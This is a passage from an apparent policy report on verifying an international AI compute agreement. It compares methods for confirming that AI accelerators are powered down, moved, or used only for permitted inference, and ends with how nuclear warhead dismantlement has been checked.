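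A meter is more likely to reveal a 16-kilowatt draw when all the accelerators are supposed to be off, but still not reliably. That draw is 1.6% of the remaining 1 megawatt, and a pump or a few electric heaters could account for it. A meter built for 100 megawatts is also less accurate near the bottom of its range. Newer hardware is even harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, 16 H100-equivalents of hardware two years newer than the H100 would draw only about 6 kilowatts.

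Opening the branch breakers makes this measurement much easier, because the inspector then looks for any current in a circuit that should carry none, rather than a small addition to a large load. A rack with four H100 servers holds 32 accelerators and draws more than 30 kilowatts at full load, so 16 accelerators would account for half of that rack's normal power. Even one idle accelerator needs a live circuit, which a voltage tester at the rack would detect. Disconnecting the branches also separates the accelerators from the pumps and lights that have to stay on.

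At 32 accelerators to a rack, 100,000 accelerators fill 3,125 racks. Racks usually have two supplies in case one fails, so the host would have to open about 6,250 breakers. Inspectors could save work by instead sealing a few dozen larger breakers upstream and then testing a random sample of racks, as they did for the baseline inventory. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI hardware and ordinary computing in separate buildings, partly because an operator can then unplug a whole data center without cutting off unrelated services.

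Hidden generators are the most serious way to evade a meter on the grid connection. Many data centers have diesel generators and at least a day's fuel. These generators burn about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so the 700 megawatt-hours needed for an illegal run would take about 175,000 liters. A site with enough fuel to run at 100 megawatts for a day would hold more than three times as much, so it could complete the run after the site meter had fallen to zero.

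A fall in demand on the grid is weak evidence that anything has been switched off. Vercellino and colleagues describe a 2024 event in Virginia in which 1.5 gigawatts of data center load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds after a fault on a power line. The drop would have looked like a huge shutdown to the grid operator.

Inspectors would have to seal or meter each generator's output and limit the fuel on site to what the safety systems need. A 100-megawatt restart on diesel would be obvious to anyone nearby, because it would take about 40 large generators, which produce noise and exhaust, and a long run would need many tanker trucks of fuel. A state could conceivably conceal a bigger source. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. But a portable generator would be enough to restart 16 accelerators.

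**Bypassed meters.** A host could also run a cable around a meter, or tamper with its sensors so that it reads low. Measuring the same electricity in more than one place can reveal this. Power from the grid and the generators should equal the sum of the branch loads plus known losses. If the site meter shows 1 megawatt and the branches add up to 2, at least one meter has been bypassed or tampered with. Even if a host falsified every meter consistently, the electricity company's records and the heat from the accelerators could still expose it.

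**Other loads as cover.** The host might say that an extra megawatt went to ordinary servers in the next hall. Inspectors can ask to see that hall, or have the host switch those servers off for a minute and watch whether the load falls. Fast meters might also help inspectors detect a training run. As Vercellino and colleagues explain, thousands of accelerators working in step on one run make a site's demand swing by megawatts, which ordinary servers would rarely do. But the host could smooth the swings with batteries.

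Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that hosts will be able to circumvent power meters and similar external sensors until there has been much more research. They focus mostly on the harder problem of working out from such measurements what accelerators are computing. Confirming that a circuit has no power takes far less interpretation, but their warning about tampering applies to both.

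### Heat and coolant

Nearly all the electricity that an accelerator uses ends up as heat, and the host has to put that heat somewhere. This gives inspectors a check that does not depend on the electrical meters. In a liquid-cooled system, the heat that the coolant carries away each second is

mass flow × 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per °C × temperature rise

If water warms by 10°C as it passes through the servers, removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2,400 liters a second. Removing 16 kilowatts takes about 0.4 liters a second, roughly the flow of two or three kitchen taps. Sensors on the main pipes would easily detect the larger flow but could miss the smaller one. Once the host has drained the pipes, any flow is suspicious, just as any current on a dead circuit would be. The host could still cool a few servers without the pipes, using room air or a portable chiller.

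Inside a hall, a handheld infrared camera would show a single running server by its warm exhaust. Thermal imaging from outside is much cruder. The heat sensor on the Landsat satellites, whose images are free, has a resolution of about 100 meters. It might show whether a large site's cooling equipment is running, but it would not detect 16 kilowatts. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists thermal images of data centers among subjects for future research, so it would be premature to rely on them.

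A host could hide the accelerators' heat by sending warm water into a sewer or river, but the warm discharge would be detectable. It could also run the accelerators in a building that is warm anyway, such as a laundry. That is hard to detect from outside, but the host would first have to get the accelerators out of the data center, past the seals and cameras.

### Seals, cameras and people

Disconnecting the network limits what accelerators can do if they are turned back on, though it doesn't show that they are off. With no cables between servers, 100,000 H100s become 12,500 separate groups of eight, each below the draft treaty's threshold. This works less well for a GB200 NVL72 rack, which would still have the capacity of roughly 180 H100s with every outside cable removed, so technicians would also have to remove its internal switches. A host could later lay new cables, perhaps in days,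 but it would have to work in every row of the hall.

Seals can go on the open breakers, rack doors, generator switches, coolant valves and storage crates. Inspectors put similar seals on closed chemical weapons plants awaiting demolition. An ordinary seal shows tampering only when someone looks at it, and checking 6,250 breaker seals at two minutes each would take more than 200 hours. An electronic seal can report tampering immediately. One common design sends light through a loop of optical fiber and records the time if the light stops.

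A host could cheat without breaking the seals by taking off a rack's side panel instead of opening the door, or by powering the rack from a lighting circuit while the sealed breaker stays open. Sixteen accelerators need only about as much power as two home car chargers. Inspectors would find hidden power supplies by testing the racks themselves for voltage and looking for cables not on the plans. Hosts may also break seals and blame a fire alarm or a burst pipe. Some of these explanations will be true, so the parties should agree in advance how soon an inspector must see the damage. Several accidents at the same row of racks would call for a full recount.

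Cameras can catch attempts to bypass a seal, because somebody has to enter the hall to lay the cable. They work well at a powered-down site because nothing in the hall should move, so software can flag any movement, and a foreign inspector can learn little from dark screens. But a cheating host could feed the system an old recording, which would look the same as live footage of the empty hall. To prevent this, the camera can sign each image with a secret key, and inspectors can place a light in view that flashes in a pattern the host cannot predict. Inspectors would still need an explanation for any gaps in the recording, and the cameras need their own batteries because the host controls the building's power.

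Resident inspectors are the most flexible check. They can follow an unfamiliar cable, feel warm air behind a rack, or hear the fans of a server that should be off. Scher and colleagues mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten staff, so covering the 99 large sites in Epoch AI's database would take roughly a thousand. The host can obstruct inspectors by declaring an area unsafe or delaying their passes. It can also expel them, but the verifying side would know that had happened, whereas it might miss a forged seal or a looped recording.

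Scher and Thiergart suggest making all this easier by taking the accelerators out of their racks and stacking them on a table. There they have no power, cooling or network, and a single camera can watch hundreds of them.

To secretly run 16 accelerators at a well-monitored site, a host would need an unmetered power source, a way to remove the heat, and technicians who could do the work without appearing on camera. Running 16 undeclared accelerators in another building would probably be easier. As monitoring at declared sites tightens, a better search for undeclared sites soon does more against small violations than further tightening would.

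### Iran and North Korea

Under two nuclear agreements, the host shut down equipment but did not destroy it. In both cases, the host eventually ended the monitoring openly.

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, when it reached an agreement with six world powers in July 2015. The agreement let it keep enriching with 5,060 of them at Natanz. Another 1,044 could stay installed at Fordow, an underground site, but without uranium. Iranian technicians removed about 13,000 others and stored them in a hall at Natanz under IAEA seals and cameras. They finished by 16 January 2016, less than three months after the work could formally begin.

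The arrangement broke down after the United States withdrew in May 2018. In September 2019 Iran began reinstalling groups of advanced centrifuges that it had agreed to keep out of use, and the IAEA confirmed it that month. Fordow's centrifuges were still in place, with their pipes and wiring, and they were enriching again by 9 November, four days after Iran's president announced the restart.

Iran then restricted monitoring in stages. From February 2021 the IAEA's cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings. In June 2022 Iran had 27 of the cameras removed. The IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made, and could not reconstruct the missing period. In July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation and the remaining inspectors left. Inspectors could easily count the stored centrifuges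 while they could see them, but after a gap of more than a year, the old count was weak evidence of what Iran had.

North Korea disabled nuclear facilities as well as having them sealed. In July 2007 it shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and the plants that made its fuel and extracted plutonium from the used fuel, and IAEA inspectors sealed them. That November, American specialists began to supervise "disablement", eleven steps meant to make a restart take about a year. Workers cut cooling pipes at the reactor and removed machinery that handled the used fuel. They had completed eight steps by mid-2008, and on 27 June North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

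The talks then stalled over how to verify North Korea's declaration. In September 2008 the IAEA removed its seals and cameras from the plutonium plant at North Korea's request. The IAEA put them back in October, after the United States took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors for good. Within two weeks it announced that the plant was running, and it later said it had finished processing 8,000 fuel rods by the end of August.

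The reactor took longer. North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and satellite images showed steam about five months later. Instead of rebuilding the cooling tower, workers had connected the reactor to a different cooling system. This suggests that removing hard-to-replace parts from a data center can delay a restart by months, but that a host with time to improvise may need less of the original equipment than inspectors expect. Spare power supplies and pumps are also much easier to buy than reactor parts.

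### Whether powered-down accelerators invite a race

Some critics object to powering down accelerators at all, because both sides could immediately restart a large stock of them if an agreement collapsed. Each side would also have a reason to restart first, because it couldn't be sure that the other hadn't already begun. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a 2026 essay by one of that plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously decaying within ten years.

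AI 2040's *Plan A* tries to prepare for this with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would put its new data centers where the other could easily destroy them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Both sides would also keep reserves of chips in "cold storage", which they would be entitled to restart if the deal failed. The reserves would be smaller than the working stock and would preserve the balance of power from before the deal. Inspectors would have to confirm that these reserves stayed off while the deal held.

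The research group Forethought criticizes the plan in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The "dry tinder" is the computing capacity that Plan A would let both countries go on building. Capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more capacity makes AI progress about five times faster once AI systems do the research themselves. Progress would then be 25 times faster if the deal failed in 2033 than if it had failed at the start, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. Research that would have taken a year at the start would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

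This criticism is mostly about the growing stock of working accelerators, so it applies only partly to accelerators that the host has powered down. If factories stop making new accelerators, restarting the old ones returns the world to roughly the hardware it had before. But if the factories keep running and the new accelerators go into storage, the stock of usable accelerators grows just as it does in Plan A. Forethought leans toward an alternative that would ban new chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software.

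Better software also makes a restart more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of a given ability takes a third as many operations each year. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators restarted after three years could train a model that would have needed 2.7 million at the start. That is one reason their draft treaty restricts research as well as hardware.

The stored reserves would give China a strong reason not to carry out the destruction on which the plan depends. Forethought puts the American share of the reserves at 80% and the Chinese share at 8%, with 12% for everyone else. In the working stock of 2040, China would have more than half as much capacity as the United States. If both sides destroyed their working data centers and fell back on the reserves, China would have only a tenth as much. The leading country may refuse any reserve that doesn't copy the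 old balance, even though such a reserve may be the worst kind for the country that was catching up.

The main reply to the objection is that reversibility makes agreement easier. At the prices Scher and colleagues quote, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion in 2025. A government unsure about the danger or its rival's honesty may agree to switch off accelerators that it would refuse to destroy. Scher and colleagues consider the argument that destroying accelerators would give everyone more time to react to a violation, but conclude that the extra time is not clearly worth the loss. They are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

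Their draft would also slow withdrawal by requiring a country to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either hand its larger clusters over to approved control or make them permanently inoperable. That would restrain a government that wants to leave by the rules, but would do little against one that has decided to race. Scher and colleagues concede that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

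The danger posed by a powered-down stock depends largely on how quickly it can be restarted. If both sides can resume training within hours, each has to act on its first suspicion. If a restart takes two months and begins with visible steps, such as trucks arriving at a storage site, a government that hears a rumor has time to check it before acting. The parties could lengthen the restart time by handing over essential parts, such as power supplies or network switches, to the other side or to a neutral country. The host would then have to replace those parts before restarting, and large orders for them would be a warning. The host would still own its accelerators and would get the parts back if both governments agreed to resume.

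## Confirming that accelerators were moved and do only permitted work

When a host moves its accelerators to an approved site, inspectors have to track them in transit and then keep checking that they do only permitted work. Freight companies and customs officers already know how to do most of what the move requires, although no state has moved accelerators under such an agreement. The methods for checking the work have mostly been only designed or tested on a small scale in laboratories.

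### Following a shipment

Suppose a host has to move 10,000 H100s to an approved site 600 kilometers away. The 1,250 servers that hold them weigh about 160 tonnes in total, or roughly eight truckloads. The host wants to keep 50 accelerators and has made 50 dummies with copied labels to send in their place.

Before loading, inspectors read the serial number and cryptographic identity of every accelerator, compare them with the baseline inventory, and run a timed test on a random sample. They seal each server's lid, note which container each server goes into, and seal the container doors. The two sides agree on a route and a latest arrival time, and a tracker in each container records its position. At the destination, inspectors examine the container seals before anyone opens the doors, then check the lid seals and read every accelerator's identity again. The departure and arrival lists must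 match, and the host has to explain any difference before it puts the shipment into service.

Which check exposes the 50 dummies depends on when the host makes the swap:

| Time of the swap | Checks that would miss the dummies | Checks that could expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Before loading | Count, labels, weight, seals | Cryptographic identity and timed tests, at departure or arrival |
| On the road | Count, labels, weight | Seals, tracker, and the identity and timed tests at arrival |
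| After arrival | All the shipment checks | Lid seals, repair records, later identity checks |

If the dummies are in the servers before loading, the count and weight will both be correct. The identity check will expose all 50 dummies unless the host has extracted the private keys of the accelerators it kept, in which case the timed test is the main protection. A random sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of including at least one dummy, and a sample of 580 has a 95% chance. If inspectors miss the dummies, they will seal them into their servers as genuine, and the two lists will match. Inspectors can still find them at the destination, where the host has to install and test all 10,000 accelerators anyway. If inspectors run the timed test on every accelerator there, all 50 dummies will fail.

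A swap on the road is harder for the host. Fifty accelerators fill seven servers, which a few people with a forklift could swap at a roadside warehouse in an hour. The drive takes about eight hours, so a ten-hour limit would leave them enough time. Time limits mainly rule out slower work, such as taking modules out of the servers one by one. The seals and the tracker give stronger protection, because the host would have to forge a container seal and seven lid seals and also explain the stop. The host could still feed the tracker false satellite signals or send the tracker ahead in a car, so an inspector should travel with the convoy.

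The host might wait until the shipment is over to divert accelerators. If 5% of the accelerators fail each year, technicians at the new site replace about ten a week. In five weeks they could remove 50 working accelerators as "failures" and install 50 dummies. Inspectors can prevent this by treating each repair as a small shipment and testing the accelerator reported as failed before it leaves the building.

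Some genuine accelerators will break in transit and fail the timed test on arrival. An accelerator that fails is probably still genuine if it passed the test at departure and arrived behind unbroken seals, which is a good reason to test more than the minimum sample before loading.

Inspectors also have to check the old site. If the host kept 50 real accelerators, it could easily run them there, because the building still has power, cooling and a network. The host may also have accelerators that it never declared. Inspectors should search the halls, the spare-parts store and the repair workshop, and watch the exits from before the first truck leaves until the search is over. Afterwards they can open the breakers and leave a meter in place. Fifty H100s would draw about 50 kilowatts, which should stand out in an empty building that needs little power beyond lighting.

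An intact hall remains a risk even after a search finds no accelerators, because a host with a new supply could refill it within weeks, as xAI's 19-day start in Memphis suggests. Inspectors would have to keep returning until the host had removed the transformers and cooling equipment or put the building to another use.

### Location reports from the chips

Between visits, inspectors would like to know that the accelerators are still where they left them. Some accelerators can help by reporting their own location. A server at a known place asks for the same signature that inspectors use to identify an accelerator, made with the key in its chip, and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers a millisecond in optical fiber, and the signal has to go there and back, so

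distance ≤ 100 kilometers × round-trip time in milliseconds

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the accelerator is at most 500 kilometers from the server. Servers in several cities narrow the area further. The host can delay a reply to make the accelerator seem farther away, but can do little to make it seem closer.

Cables take detours, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign, so timing gives only an approximate location. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays an account in Tech Times, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, equivalent to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. That is usually enough to show that an accelerator is in the right country, but not whether it is in the approved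 data center or in a warehouse across the city.

NVIDIA already has a tool of this kind. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as optional software that the company had shown privately but not yet released. TechInformed explained that the customer installs the software, which estimates an accelerator's location partly from how long messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use the tool, called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that the tool is free. NVIDIA's staff will also check hardware in person at customers' sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

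Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that refused. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports work only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the H100. The tool is a commercial measure against smuggling, and customers who want to keep buying accelerators have a reason to cooperate. A state secretly breaking an agreement has a reason to evade the tool and far greater means to do so.

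Such a state would probably try to obtain the key. NVIDIA says the chip's key is the basis for a signed report on the hardware, which a remote service compares with a known-good reference. A host that had copied the keys of 50 accelerators could load them into one small computer at the approved site. The computer would answer every request on time while the accelerators trained a model somewhere else. Without the keys, the host would have to pass each request on to the real accelerators. If they were 500 kilometers away, this would add at least 5 milliseconds, which the server would detect.

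NVIDIA also says the exchange typically happens once, when a job starts. Inspectors would have to repeat it at unpredictable times, using their own servers near the site. Even then, they would not learn who was using the accelerator or for what, because a customer abroad can rent it remotely. Location reports are therefore best used as an inexpensive alarm between inspections.

### Limiting the links between racks

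An accelerator in the right building can still do forbidden work. Suppose the rules allow a site to run approved models but not to train models. When a model is run, which is called inference, it takes in a prompt and produces a few kilobytes of text, and the file that stores the model doesn't change. Training changes that file, and it requires the accelerators to repeatedly calculate corrections to the model and share them with each other. The site also has to store the changed model during training.

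The simplest check limits how fast racks can exchange data, because training a model across racks requires them to share corrections to it. Large data centers usually have a fast internal network for traffic between racks and a separate network for prompts and answers. Inspectors could have the host remove the fast network and cap the other one at, say, 10 megabytes a second for each rack. That would be enough for text, since even a rack that produced a million tokens (word fragments) a second would send only about 4 megabytes a second. A full set of corrections to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte and would take 28 hours to send.

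Researchers have learned, for commercial reasons, to train models with much less communication, which makes inspection harder. In methods such as DiLoCo, each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model and shares its corrections only occasionally. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained with a related method using about 20 copies. The corrections were compressed 146-fold and shared every 30 training steps.

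The same compression would shrink a trillion-parameter update from 4 terabytes, at four bytes per parameter, to about 27 gigabytes, which a capped rack could send in 46 minutes. If 30 steps take five minutes, the rack computes for five minutes and then waits for 46, so training runs about ten times slower. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 70 hours instead of seven. This rough estimate may overstate how well cheating would work, because a site that size would need about 550 copies of the model if each large rack had its own.

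A cap on outside links also doesn't prevent training inside one rack. A single GB200 NVL72 rack, with the capacity of roughly 180 H100s, would need about 160 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. It would need 16 days to reach 10²³, the draft treaty's lower cap on further training of existing models.

Removing cables is cheap and reveals no secrets, and inspectors can see that the cables are gone. The restriction mainly burdens services that move a lot of data, such as video, and models too large for one rack. The host also needs a separate, supervised way to load approved models, since a terabyte file would take more than a day to arrive under the bandwidth cap. No published test shows how much a cap would slow a determined host in a large data center.

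### Recording traffic and recomputing samples

A more ambitious approach is to check that everything leaving the accelerators is what an approved model would have produced. In the most detailed design, by Cankaya, a glass splitter copies the light in each fiber that enters or leaves a group of servers. A simple device called a network tap turns the copied traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the traffic changes. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the full records.

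Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host has to feed the matching records into a sealed set of computers at the site. The computers check that the records match the hashes, run the approved model again on the recorded prompts, and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. The host cannot rewrite the chosen records, because it handed over the hashes before it knew which ones the inspector would choose. A missing record counts as a failed check. An answer that does not match may be a sign of cheating or a technical fault, so it leads to an investigation.

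Neither government would trust a computer that the other built. Cankaya proposes putting a computer from each side in the sealed environment, giving both the same records, and releasing a result only if the two computers agree. The host's equipment then resends the result with altered timing, in case the inspector's computer has hidden a message in the signal. A splitter lets the inspector confirm that the host passed on the right result. A deliberate fault could still leak one bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

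If the computers recheck one answer in every 1,000, a host that sends out 1,000 false answers has a 63% chance of being caught at least once, and one that sends out 3,000 has a 95% chance. If no answer can be larger than a megabyte, 3,000 answers carry at most 3 gigabytes, far less than the terabyte in a full set of corrections. Inspectors would also need to limit how much computing each answer may use, because otherwise the host could run a long training job and return only a short answer.

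Cankaya's targets are for the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors, and to be ready for installation in weeks or months. Several problems stand in the way. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, because accelerators may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Software can fix the order, but this sometimes slows the computation. Much of the traffic, such as staff logins and file transfers, is also unrelated to prompts, and the host would have to be able to explain that too.

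*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops the recording half of the method. It leaves open how inspectors would decide whether a recorded job is allowed, and it excludes undeclared accelerators.

The public tests are still small. *Fides*, an open-source software test bed, simulates a device that hides a training step among permitted jobs. Each round of random checks has about a 46% chance of exposing the step, and ten rounds together have a more than 99.7% chance. The mathematics is sound, but the records are synthetic, and a real host would try to make training look like inference. *Fides* also summarizes a status report by Amodo Design, a hardware company that is building prototypes for Plan A. Amodo divided the necessary engineering into 17 areas and graded only four as active. Most of the others had not started or were behind schedule. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building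 a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the field as a small group of engineers, so a shortage of people may explain some of the delay.

### Clearing memory

Training also depends on keeping the partly trained model. If inspectors could periodically erase everything a rack has stored and let the host reload only approved files, a secret run would lose its progress each time, and the host would have to send it back through the capped link. That progress is the sum of all changes since training began, which does not compress well, unlike the corrections from a few steps. At a cap of 10 megabytes per second, sending back a terabyte of changes would take 28 hours, so the run could not restore its progress before the next daily erasure.

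Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test that fills a rack's memory, so inspectors don't have to trust the host's report that it is empty. The inspector sends a short random seed, and the rack computes from it enough numbers to fill all its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. Each number depends on many earlier ones, so the rack can't recompute a missing number in time. In Amodo's setup, recomputing one takes at least 65,536 steps, and a processor can do only about 41,000 in a millisecond. A rack can therefore pass only if it has stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

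Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and erased an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured the speed on a server with H200s, a successor to the H100. Based on that measurement, erasing the working memory and the accelerators' own memory in one tray of a GB200 rack would take about 43 minutes. A host that did this once a day would lose 3% of its computing time.

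Disks are the slowest part to clear. Amodo's one-terabyte test disk slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about 95 minutes to fill. Extrapolating from this one disk, Amodo estimates that filling the 15 terabytes of disks in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours, though filling several disks at once might be faster. The estimate is sometimes misquoted as a measured result for a whole rack, with more than 100 terabytes left uncleared. Amodo expects that less than a gigabyte or so would remain uncleared once engineers have built a minimal operating system for the purpose, but it has not yet shown this on a rack.

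The host could avoid most of the delay by keeping disks out of the monitored racks and loading approved models from a separate, supervised store. All the memory in the group still has to be full at the same time, or the host could move its data from one tray to the next just ahead of the erasure. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to clear it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

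A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. With one, the host could prove that an answer came from an approved model and a recorded prompt while keeping the model secret. Inspectors would not need a sealed room or a computer that both sides trust. Cankaya treats these proofs as a possible replacement for the sealed computers if the proofs become practical.

The usual objection to these proofs is that they take too much computation, but inspectors need them only for random samples. Existing systems can take hundreds of seconds to prove one answer from a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In an informal experiment with tiny models, the proof took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. If proofs took a million times as long, a host that set aside 0.1% of its computing capacity could prove one token in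 every billion.

Whether that is enough depends on how much data a false token can carry. A host could produce about a billion false tokens before it should expect to fail a proof. At 4 bytes per token, it could smuggle out only 4 gigabytes. If it could also hide data in the model's intermediate results, at perhaps 30 kilobytes per token, the total would be 30 terabytes, enough for many full updates. The proof may also have to cover every earlier token in a conversation, which could require thousands of times more computation. Design mistakes in such proofs have also let false statements pass.

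Proofs could also apply to training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that rules based on the amount of computing used in training currently depend on companies' own reports. They dispute the common view that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for the largest training runs, but inspectors would be unwise to plan on having such proofs for now.

### Whether to check inference alone

These methods work best if the rule bans all training. Plan A would start with such a ban and allow verified training later, and Lui says people working on verification increasingly favor the same order. She thinks inference-only checks have some use, but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them.

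The case for starting with inference is that it is much easier to define than training. Anyone with the approved model can recompute an answer from the prompt, which is at most a few megabytes. To recompute one step of a training run, the checker also needs the exact state of the run at that step. For a trillion-parameter model, that state can exceed 10 terabytes, millions of times more than the prompt. A limit on the size of each job's inputs therefore separates inference from training quite cleanly. If the rule allowed some training, inspectors would have to judge which runs were permitted, how large they were, and whether a host had split one big run into many small ones.

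But an inference-only rule also stops useful training, such as training that makes models safer or produces small models for medicine. Lui says training is arguably harder to verify, but that verifying it would let some training continue within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Governments may find such an agreement easier to accept and keep. Plan A eventually needs verified training, because the AI Futures Project wants companies in several countries to keep improving their models slowly under the deal.

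Inference can also be part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer uses the scores to improve the model. A host could generate the answers on 100,000 monitored accelerators and then use them to train the model on a much smaller hidden cluster. Recomputation would not detect this, because every answer would pass as the genuine output of an approved model. Inspectors would have to examine what the answers were for and where they went, which requires the kind of judgment that an inference-only rule was supposed to avoid.

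A reply in the comments on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the forum version of Cankaya's paper, suggests a compromise in which inspectors verify inference first and audit finished models until they can verify training. That is reasonable for models the host admits to having, but an audit cannot cover models it has hidden. Working on both kinds of verification now takes less extra work than it may seem, because both need the same taps, stored records and sealed computers. An agreement signed in the next year or so would still have to rely mainly on inference-only checks, or on people.

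### Inspectors inside the companies

Whole-lab inspection relies on people. AI Frontiers argues that it could begin at once because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log every computing job. A company could give inspectors read-only access to these systems. The inspectors could start with the largest jobs and use AI agents to search the rest for anything suspicious.

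Suppose a company logs a three-day job on 5,000 accelerators as serving customers. An inspector could read the job's code, check whether customers received and paid for that much service, and question the engineer who started it. To hide a training run, the company would have to falsify the code, the customer records and the engineer's account consistently, and rely on everyone involved to keep quiet. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists protection for whistleblowers alongside audits by people. The two would reinforce each other here, because an employee who knows that a job is fake needs someone to tell and protection when they do. Whistleblower protection would help much less if the government itself had ordered the deception.

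The logs are the weak point, because the company being inspected produces them. Dean and Larsen, whose plan also depends on company logs, think the basic version would not withstand serious attempts to cheat. They argue that with further measures auditors could hold the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for a slowdown that limits how much of its capacity a company uses for research, but it is not accurate enough for a ban on training. If 6% of a site with 100,000 H100s went unnoticed, those 6,000 accelerators would reach 10²⁴ operations in about five days. Inspectors would do better to combine the logs with some of the physical checks, such as capped links and power meters, which don't depend on the company's honesty.

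Whole-lab inspections would expose more confidential information than Cankaya's design, which would let only hashes and verdicts leave the site. Inspectors would see source code, plans, internal messages and probably some customers' data. The host can protect the models fairly well because they are so large. A terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak through a hidden channel that carried 1,000 bits a second. But a better training method might fit on a page, and an inspector could memorize it.

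The country with the better methods would lose more from this, so it has more reason to hold out for instruments that don't reveal its secrets. AI Frontiers expects that whole-lab inspection could support a slowdown for many years, during which both countries could develop such instruments. The host could then reduce the inspectors' access, but they would still know what they had learned.

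## How warhead dismantlement has been checked

Nuclear weapons experts have been trying to reconcile inspection with secrecy since the 1960s. An inspector who watches every step of a warhead's dismantlement can be sure that it is gone, but also learns much about how to build one. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire the weapons, and even nuclear powers keep design secrets from each other. The inspector therefore has to confirm that the warhead was real and that the host took it apart, but must not learn its design.

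No treaty has yet put warhead dismantlement under this kind of inspection. Nuclear powers have destroyed an estimated 60,000 warheads, according to the University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022), but no foreign inspectors confirmed it. The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited ready-to-use weapons, and Baker notes that on-site inspections under them mostly involved simple measurements. Expert knowledge about checking dismantlement comes from research and exercises, and only some of the exercises used real warheads.

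### The usual sequence

Most current work follows a model from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). The partnership began in late 2014 and involves experts from 30 countries, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022). Its model has 14 steps, from removing a warhead from its missile to disposing of the material. This table covers the steps around dismantlement itself.

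| Step | What happens | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | The host states the warhead's type, serial number and location | What inspectors have to confirm |
| Authenticate | A detector compares the radiation from the closed container with the declaration | The object could be the declared warhead |
| Seal | Inspectors tag and seal the container | The same object reaches the dismantlement room |
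| Sweep the room | Inspectors search the room with radiation detectors and seal its unused exits | The host has not hidden nuclear material there |
| Dismantle | The host's technicians work behind a screen | Nothing directly |
| Account for the parts | Detectors find nuclear material in one outgoing container and none in the others | The nuclear material has left the room, apart from the explosives |
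| Sweep again | Inspectors repeat the search | No nuclear material stayed behind |

In this sequence, inspectors check everything that enters or leaves the room but do not see the work inside. If the room was empty beforehand, one warhead went in, and the plutonium came out in its own container, they can conclude that the warhead has been taken apart. That conclusion is only as reliable as their checks. The host could still put the plutonium core into a new warhead later, so the core has to go to a monitored store.

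A planner of a German-French exercise told NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, that dismantlement is the crucial moment because the chain of custody has to break temporarily. It is also when the host worries most about secrets. Participants in an earlier discussion exercise, described in IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, concluded that inspectors from several countries should be able to monitor dismantlement, though tough challenges remained.

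### Attributes and templates

Inspectors have to confirm that an object is a warhead before it goes behind the screen. They can measure a few attributes that any warhead of its kind should have, or compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead they already accept as genuine.

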